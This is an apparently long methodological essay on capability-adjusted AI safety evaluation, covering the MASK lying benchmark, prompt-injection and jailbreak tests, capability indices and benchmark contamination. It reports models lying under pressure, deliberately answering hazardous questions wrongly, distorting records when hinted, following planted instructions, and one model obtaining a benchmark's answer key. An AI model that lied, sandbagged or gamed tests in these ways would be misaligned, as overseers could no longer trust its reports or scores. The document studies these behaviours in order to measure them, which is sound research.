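A model can also state a falsehood when it has the right answer. Most truthfulness tests compare a model's statement only with the facts, so they cannot distinguish lies from errors. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also measures the model's belief, defined as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to say something else. The benchmark counts a statement that differs from this belief as a lie and a belief that differs from the truth as an inaccuracy, so a model that repeats a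 false belief under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

Each of the 1,500 examples pairs a checkable proposition, such as a poverty rate for a given year, with a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The model responds in that situation, then is asked about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. A second language model converts every reply into a value for the proposition, and ordinary code compares the values. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. With that much grading error, a small gap, such as the one between the lie rates of GPT-4o (44.5%) and GPT-4.5 Preview (43.5%), is weak evidence of a real difference.

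Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that combined accuracy and honesty into one score could have shown steady progress on truthfulness while the larger models were lying more.

The honesty score may still partly reflect inability, because it equals one minus the share of examples on which the model lies, and a model with no consistent belief about a proposition cannot lie about it. Suppose a small model has no consistent belief on 30% of the examples and lies on 40% of the others. Its lie rate is 0.70 × 0.40 = 28%. A large model lacks a consistent belief on only 5% and lies on 35% of the others, for a lie rate of 33%. The large model lies less often when it has a belief to contradict, yet its honesty score is lower, at 67% against 72%. Part of the −0.60 could arise this way, but the paper's main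 chart doesn't show how much, because it puts evasions, refusals and missing beliefs in a single category. A lie rate computed only over examples with a consistent belief would compare models better.

### A metric that contains accuracy

Sometimes ability gets in through the formula for the metric. The Brier score, which mixes accuracy with calibration, is the clearest case because it splits neatly into two terms. Suppose a model attaches a confidence c to each answer. The score averages the squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Writing a(c) for the share of right answers among those given with confidence c, the decomposition that Ren and colleagues use in *Safetywashing* is:

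Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The first term is the calibration error. The second, the refinement term, does not depend on whether the stated confidence is right, and it shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy.

A model that is right 90% of the time with a stated confidence of 100% on every answer has a Brier score of (0.9 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A second model that is right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 60% on every answer has a score of 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first model scores far better even though it is overconfident and the second model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly.

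Real models show the same effect. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between chat models' accuracy and their Brier scores, but only 20.1% between accuracy and the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the first term. For image classifiers the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Across models, the Brier score therefore mostly measures accuracy, though it still works for comparing two calibration methods on one model, where accuracy hardly changes.

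Ren and colleagues recommend the calibration error in both settings, but that omits useful information. A third model, also right 60% of the time, might express full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. Its calibration error is zero, like that of the model that always says 60%, but its users can tell exactly which answers to trust. The difference appears only in the refinement term, which is 0 for this model and 0.24 for the other. Anyone who removes accuracy from a metric should check whether other useful information is lost too. Here a sensible report would give the calibration error, the accuracy and some measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

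### What the remedies cost

Scoring each stage separately is the most direct remedy, and it needs a reliable sign that the model has followed an instruction. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses a test called SEP, in which each planted instruction has a marker word that will almost certainly appear in the response if the model obeys and almost never otherwise. Even a weak model can produce a word, so the result depends little on ability. The test is not very realistic, however, and Evtimov and colleagues object that an agent's willingness to print a harmless phrase may be poor evidence of whether an attacker could cause real damage. Their own test has realistic goals, but it needs a language model to judge whether the agent went astray, and that judge can be wrong. Used together, the two tests show both whether a model follows planted instructions and what happens when it does.

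A model's score on harmless versions of the same tasks estimates how often it could complete the harmful ones if it tried. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote each harmful task as a harmless one on the same topic. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless ones, so the harmless score was a very good estimate for that model. The match was looser for GPT-4o, which scored 84.2% and 89.9% respectively.

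The harmless tasks have to be about as difficult as the harmful ones. Evtimov and colleagues also ran five of their setups on ordinary web tasks from an older benchmark, without attacks. Those setups completed 2% to 21% of the ordinary tasks, but 56% to 82% of the easy user tasks in WASP, even with attacks present. Dividing by one of these completion rates would give a very different estimate of restraint from dividing by the other.

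Dividing the attack success rate by the harmless-task completion rate also magnifies random variation when the model is weak. If an agent completes 5 of 100 harmless tasks and 1 of 100 attacks, it appears to follow 20% of planted instructions. One more successful attack would make that 40%. For very weak models, a harmless version mainly shows that the test can't measure restraint.

In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure capability separately for each kind of misbehaviour they test, rather than using a single figure for ability. They check whether the same model does the permitted thing when nothing pushes it the other way. In PropensityBench, the approved tool always returns an error, so nobody can see whether the model would have managed to use it. Qi and colleagues added a version in which that tool works. They also had models fill in official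 records from given facts. When the task hinted that a different account was wanted, the average rate of distorted records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. Inability is a poor explanation for the rise, because the models had largely reported the facts faithfully without the hint.

A test needs a reference score when the misbehaviour is pretending to be unable. Qi and colleagues told models to answer incorrectly wherever a correct answer could help someone do harm. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell by 19.6 to 39.3 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on harmless ones fell by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Without the harmless questions for comparison, a low score on the hazardous ones could have been mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

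These references mostly establish that a model can do the right thing, which rules out inability to comply as the reason it broke a rule. A tester also needs evidence about whether the model can perform the forbidden act, because a well-behaved model may simply be unable to misbehave. Qi and colleagues partly address this by comparing a risky tool that needs detailed inputs with one that needs none.

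This design requires many runs, with 39,165 planned for just seven models. The researchers examined 16 public evaluations and found none that combined their four requirements: paired conditions, a capability reference for each risk, the same models throughout, and one condition shared by all the risks. An evaluation of a single kind of misbehaviour needs only the first two, because the others matter only for comparing different kinds.

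Refusals and invalid outputs need their own columns in any test design. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* lists abstentions and unreadable outputs separately, and Qi and colleagues count a refusal to fill in a record as neither a distortion nor a faithful report. But their test of deliberate underperformance counts anything other than a single valid choice as wrong, so its results don't distinguish refusals from deliberate errors. Separate columns make it harder to rank models by a single number, and someone has to decide which column each output belongs in.

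Invalid outputs are rarely spread evenly across models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, gave models the same kind of problem in more and less demanding formats, such as producing an answer or only choosing between answers. The more demanding formats lowered scores more for smaller or less-trained models. A safety test with a demanding format is therefore likely to hide more of a weak model's ability than a strong one's, including its ability to do harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed during development that Llama-3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls in the required form, and gave them a special prompt to compensate. That difficulty may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models that Wang and colleagues tested, had the best safety score on AgentHarm.

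## Choosing a capability score

An adjusted comparison needs a capability score for each model, chosen so that models with the same score are about equally able to do what the safety test demands. Possible scores range from a single published benchmark result to an index estimated from more than a thousand results. More elaborate scores cover more models and skills but rest on more assumptions.

### Scores that need no calculation

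The simplest capability score is a model's score on one benchmark. Common choices are GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One benchmark is enough if it reflects general capability and separates all the models being compared.

Either condition can fail. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and the programming test HumanEval, although that figure may be based on as few as five models. Benchmarks also have a limited range. *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that a test with questions of similar difficulty separates models well only when their ability is near that difficulty. A test of the same length with a wide spread of difficulty covers more models, but it has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

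*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests how well single benchmarks predict another measure of ability, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. GPQA Diamond accounted for 75% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. A score combining 38 benchmarks accounted for 85%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, were less accurate than guessing the average for every model.

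A human preference rating is also easy to look up. Visitors to the website LMArena compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the site turns their votes into ratings much like those of chess players. In the chess system, known as Elo,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, accepts that such ratings can measure the odds of winning properly, but notes that a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 need not be 1,000 times better at the work. For a safety comparison there is a more practical worry. Voters may like a confident tone and dislike refusals, in which case a cautious model gets a lower rating because of the caution that the analyst wants to detect.

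Training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model, avoids this problem because nothing a model does in a test can change it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues used it in their study of lying. Its weakness is that training methods improve. Ho and colleagues write capability as

C = k × log(compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k at about 0.168 and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. The estimates ranged from no fall at all to a fiftyfold one. If six is about right, two models with the same compute but two years between them differ as much as if one had received 36 times more. Compute is a reasonable score within one model family, and a poor one for a sample that spans several years. Many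 developers also keep the figure secret.

### Combining several benchmarks

An average over several benchmarks is less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them. But the benchmark on which models differ most will dominate an average of raw scores. The usual remedy is to standardise each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Here is an invented example with three models.

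| Model | Science exam | Mathematics | Agent tasks | Standardised scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 10% | 20% | −1, −1, −1 | −1.00 |
| Q | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| R | 80% | 50% | 35% | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

The plain average gives every benchmark the same weight, while principal component analysis derives the weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix of the benchmarks.

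In the example, the exam and mathematics columns correlate perfectly, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with agent tasks. The weights come out at 0.63, 0.63 and 0.46. Projecting each model onto this direction means multiplying its standardised scores by the weights and adding them up:

P = −0.63 − 0.63 − 0.46 = −1.72
Q = 0 + 0 + 0.46 = 0.46
R = 0.63 + 0.63 + 0 = 1.26

The variance of these three numbers is 2.37, and the total variance of the three standardised columns is 3, so the first component accounts for 79% of the total. R's lead over Q is now 27% of the distance from P to R, up from 20% under the plain average, because the analysis gives less weight to the benchmark whose results differ from those of the other two.

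That is also the method's weakness. A first component measures whatever the chosen benchmarks have most in common, so the ranking can depend on which benchmarks the analyst chooses. If the analyst adds a second agent benchmark with exactly the same results as the first, Q and R tie. Adding a third puts Q ahead of R, though neither model has changed.

With real data the weights are often nearly equal, so the component will rank models much as a plain average does. In Epoch AI's analysis, the twelve largest weights ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. Missing scores are a bigger practical problem, because both methods need a complete table and few models have taken every test. Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight scores and filled each gap using the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way may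 make the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An item response model can do without a complete table. Exam designers developed this kind of model to compare students who had answered different questions. In the version that Ho and colleagues use for AI, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

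This is an S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores are close to zero for models far below that point and close to 100% for models far above it. The slope determines how quickly scores climb in between.

Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy test and a new model scores 27% on a hard one. Neither model took the other's test, but a third model took both and scored 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. With a slope of 1 on each test, the formula places the third model 1.5 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.5 units below the hard test's, so the tests are 3 units apart. The old model's 88% places it 2 units above the easy test. The new model's 27% places it 1 unit below the hard test, which is also 2 units above the easy one, so by this formula the two models are equally capable.

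A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula doesn't fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI, which publishes a continually updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

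The method needs benchmarks of different difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4, at about 126 on the index, scored 92% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, so that test alone could hardly separate it from stronger models. GPT-4 scored 1% on a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the same problems and 25% on FrontierMath.

The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A table of Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 covers about 230 models, from Meta's first LLaMA models of February 2023 to Gemini 3.7 Flash and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, but its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and includes the central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be reasonable to treat these four models as equally capable. The table has no scores for GPT-6 Astra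 or Claude Fable 5.1, so anyone comparing those models would need to look for them on the current leaderboard. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, which can exclude the small open models that academic safety studies often use.

A model's value can also change over time. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, the news site ProPakistani reported 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both values had risen by more than a point. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it fits all the data jointly, so new results can shift the values of models whose own results have not changed. An analyst should therefore take every value from the same download and give its date.

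A model's score also depends on its reasoning setting. An earlier version of the index listed some models separately by setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 with extended reasoning and 138.1 without it. If a safety test runs a model without extended reasoning, the higher score overstates what the model could do in that test.

### Why one number fits well, but not perfectly

Ho and colleagues used the fitted values to predict the original benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That is good for a formula with a single number per model, but the errors can be large. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash both have a capability score of 138.6, but Claude scored 40% on the competition mathematics problems and Gemini scored 73%.

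Some of the prediction errors vary by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, "Claudiness", also varies by developer, and the five models at the opposite end from Claude all came from OpenAI.

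Matching an Anthropic model with an OpenAI model on the first component therefore tends to pair a model better at agentic work with one better at vision and mathematics. On a safety test for agents, the Anthropic model may then be more capable than its score indicates, and a researcher comparing the two will attribute the effect of that extra skill to Anthropic's safety training or to a lack of it.

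How much to worry depends on why the benchmarks agree. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all.

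The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence. A better test would be to check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill follow the general pattern, but outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

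In a deep world, a general score can stand in for whatever skill a safety test requires, but in a contingent world it can do so only as long as developers keep improving that skill along with the rest. Detecting an instruction hidden in a web page might improve along with other skills, or one company might train for it while another neglects it.

Krakauer examined whether the common factor has changed, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025. The first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) varied by period.

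| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%, which Krakauer interprets as models becoming more specialised once some of them learned to reason at length before answering. However, four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would hold at least a third of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When he added models to a sample one by one, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

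He also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks and correlated what remained. The two hardest tests, MATH and GPQA Diamond, were still positively correlated (+0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (+0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). The average across all pairs was −0.24. This isn't evidence of specialisation, because removing a component with nearly equal weights from five benchmarks forces the average to about −1/4. The pattern of which benchmarks correlate is more informative, though still tentative with 19 models.

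Krakauer also estimated how much of the agreement comes from pooling models released years apart. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the common factor remains after the correction. For a study of models from a single year, the lower figures better indicate how well one score predicts another.

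Some researchers have responded by giving each model several scores. A four-axis version of the index from 2026 has separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It predicts test scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis can. But the average model or human group in the data had only about six test scores, and repeated runs agreed on the axes only with added assumptions, including that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed 18 models, mostly small or old, differently on the agentic axis, which is the one a safety study of agents would use.

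Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid extracting factors because factors depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are sampled. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a task demands of, for example, logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 test questions. They measure a model's ability on each scale by how demanding a question it can answer, without reference to other models. If a model has level 2 on some ability and a task demands level 4, they predict that the model will fail and can say why. Eighteen covariates are far too many for a comparison of failure rates unless the study has hundreds of models, but the profiles could still help an analyst decide which few abilities matter for a particular safety test.

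### A general score or one matched to the task

A capability score can match the safety test more closely. For a test of whether agents obey planted instructions, the analyst might use scores on ordinary tool-use tasks. For a test of invented facts, accuracy on factual questions is the obvious choice. A matched score should remove more of the effect of inability from the failure rate, especially if the contingent view is right.

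Epoch AI publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, which performs on mathematics tests as expected of a model with 160 overall. To get a domain value, a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain, so fewer models qualify. Because Epoch AI scales the domain versions to match the general index, they cannot show whether models are improving faster in one domain than in another.

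The cyber version illustrates the risk of choosing a score too closely related to the failure being studied. Epoch AI built this version from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Suppose the failure is helping a user break into a computer. Training a model to refuse such requests may lower both its cyber score and its failure rate. Adjusting for the cyber score would then remove part of the safety effect the study is meant to measure.

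General scores can have the same overlap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sometimes block a request or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how evaluators had to choose between letting the older model answer and counting the blocked task as a failure. The safeguards affected about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a score of 53%, with a refusal or a switch to the older model on 9% of tasks. How those tasks are treated could change the score by up to 9 points, more than Fable's lead of about 7 points over the next model.

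Some composites also include a safety-related measure directly, as the Intelligence Index does with hallucination. Before using any score, an analyst should list its benchmarks, drop those that measure the failure under study or something close to it, and check how the score treats refusals. For agents, ordinary tool-use tasks with no sensitive content are a good compromise, since they require the relevant skill and give a model little reason to refuse.

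When both a general and a matched score are available, it makes sense to report the comparison with each. If a gap between developers shrinks sharply under the matched score, probably either the general score didn't measure a relevant skill or the matched score partly measures the failure itself. Checking for refusals on the matched benchmarks can often show which explanation is right.

### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in ability?

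According to Epoch AI, the index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the equal spacing comes from the choice of the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, that curve places a model that scores 27% on a benchmark one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% two units above it. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores just as well but would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

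The Rasch model, a stricter kind of item response model, requires every question to have the same slope. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford, discusses its special status as "the measurement model". Under it, one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, which gives equal steps a clear meaning. Questions in real benchmarks differ in slope, so the index lacks this property. Lewis adds that even a perfect Rasch scale would have equal steps only in the odds of answering test questions correctly, not in ability at the work the questions are about.

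The choice of scale can make a large difference. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, models scoring 130, 140 and 150 are evenly spaced on the index, but their time horizons would be in the ratio 1:4:16, so the second gap would be four times the first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points higher than Opus 4.5, an ordinary step on the index, but the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. Lewis observes that, measured in minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

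Fitting a straight line can create a false difference between developers in a safety comparison. Suppose failure rates depend only on capability and halve with every ten points on the index, from 40% at 130 to 20% at 140 and 10% at 150. Developer A has the models at 130 and 140, and developer B has the one at 150. A line through A's two models predicts a failure rate of 0% at 150. B's model fails 10% of the time, so it appears to be 10 percentage points worse than its capability warrants, even though there is no developer effect. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the failure rate would remove the false gap in this case, but with real data nobody knows in advance which transformation is right.

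Comparing models with equal scores avoids most of the problem, because two models that tie on the index also tie on any scale that keeps the same order. The gap between their failure rates therefore does not depend on how the scores are spaced. This is another reason to confine a comparison to the range where both developers have models. If a study needs a fitted line or curve, the analyst can repeat the calculation with ranks in place of index values. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two across all models, so most results should barely change. A result that does change, such as a developer effect that disappears when ranks are used, depends on distances between models that the benchmark data cannot establish.

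## When the capability score is wrong: contamination, saturation and errors

The benchmark results behind a capability score contain errors, some random and some favouring particular developers. Both kinds can produce a false gap between developers in an adjusted comparison, and testing more models does not remove either kind.

### Leaked questions and near-copies

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, was especially prone to contamination because its 500 tasks and the original programmers' fixes come from public software projects that many developers use to train their models. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and urged other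 developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so these 31 account for about 6 percentage points of the score. In one of them, hidden checks required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's identifier.

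Such questioning can prove that a model has seen a task, but it doesn't measure how much this raised its score. A model may also have learned from a solution it can't recite. An analyst comparing two developers needs to know whether exposure raised one's scores more than the other's, and OpenAI's evidence doesn't show this.

Developers commonly try to prevent contamination by deleting training texts that share long strings of words or characters with a test question. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can survive this filter and still point to the answer. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens in Olmo 3's public training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes for texts that pose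 the same problem as a test question in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. Software found the closest matches in meaning, and a language model judged which ones were real duplicates.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one near-copy, and so did 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these near-copies. One of the Olmo training sets even contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

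To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo on near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half with no copies in training. It didn't rise on a related detective test, but Olmo scores near chance there, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The researchers then reduced the near-copies to 4 in every 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

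The experiment shows what contamination at that rate can do, but it doesn't measure the effect on a published score, because the searched part of Olmo's data contained no near-copies of MuSR. If the gain from contamination extends to questions that never leaked, deleting the leaked questions from a benchmark will not remove it.

### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers there even if its training data did not contain them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three cases: a search turned up a site associated with the benchmark, the model visited a page containing the question, or it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. To detect these cases, they matched web addresses against known patterns, measured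 the longest string of text a page shared with the question, and had a language model judge whether the page gave the answer away. On one hand-labelled benchmark, this procedure found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the main agent in the study came across the answers to nearly a quarter of them. Yet the researchers estimated that leaks inflated overall scores by no more than 4% on any benchmark, presumably because the agent could have answered many of the leaked questions anyway. Their estimate assumes that leaked questions are about as hard as the others, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent got 86% right when its searches turned up benchmark-related sites and 90% right otherwise, even though leaks should have helped it.

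A developer can correct for leaks after the test. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks for facts that are hard to find online, Anthropic found 11 questions on which Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had reached the answer by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the sources and ran those questions again. The model still got 8 right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a change that would hardly affect an adjusted comparison. Blocking known pages may not always be enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes a case in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answer key.

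Agents can also answer from memory questions that are meant to require search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly at least once, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% without tools, and search added 49.4 points. The second model relied on search far more, but the totals are close (73.0% and 69.8%), so an analyst might treat the two as equally good at searching. Answering from memory is not necessarily contamination, since a model can know the facts without having seen the question.

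The researchers also wrote 335 new questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the models' ranking on BrowseComp did not reliably predict their ranking on the new questions. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both tests, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

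### Training aimed at the type of test

Developers can raise a benchmark score without any leaked questions by training a model on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which left some runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Organisers didn't ban it afterwards, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

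They tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fitted the following equation to scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school mathematics test:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × N

N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal training compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards θ was small and not statistically significant on either test.

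Further experiments support practice as the explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on these tasks, the copies gained a similar advantage over the originals, which disappeared once both groups had the same further practice. The researchers also rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Newer models had no significant advantage in the original format, which scores the probability the model assigns to each answer, but had a large advantage in the new one. Memorised questions are unlikely to be the cause, because the content was the same in both formats.

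Giving the models equal practice changed their rank among 56 models on GSM8K by an average of 7.7 places, and one model's rank by 21. It also removed the Qwen 1.5 models' apparent advantage over the Llama 2 and Pythia families. Qwen's developer had openly included instruction data in the models' early training. An analyst who had used the original scores as a covariate would have overestimated the Qwen models' capability and so expected too few failures from them.

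Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ordered about 88% of pairs the same way on average, up from 76%. The first principal component accounted for 86% of the variance after fine-tuning, which suggests that some apparent differences in kinds of ability are really differences in preparation. They had excluded six benchmarks for anomalies such as fine-tuning that didn't help many of the models, so the method may work less well on a typical benchmark.

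One drawback of fine-tuning models before testing them is that the result depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the fine-tuning dataset. They used reinforcement learning instead, which strengthens responses that earn a reward. The model practises first on a single question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, where it earns a reward when its response matches the one it gives most often. On GSM8K this took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning.

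Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions' published scores averaged 27 points above the original model's, but the gap nearly vanished once all the models had equal practice. Practice may explain only part of that change, because the first scores came from other papers and the second from Wang and Heckel's own tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept an advantage, so the method doesn't make all models look alike.

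A safety comparison measures how often models fail as released, so giving every model the same practice before measuring capability is only sometimes the right correction. It helps when extra practice has only made one model better at multiple-choice questions, because that model's score then overstates the ability that matters. But if the practice taught the model to operate software, it also has that skill during the safety test, and equalising practice would hide a real difference.

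A gain that carries over to other tests is more likely to reflect real skill than one confined to a single benchmark. For example, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, trained a model on 2,852 examples of long command-line tasks after screening them for overlap with benchmarks. Its score rose by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests similar work, and by 11.7% on a test of business automation.

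### Faulty answer keys

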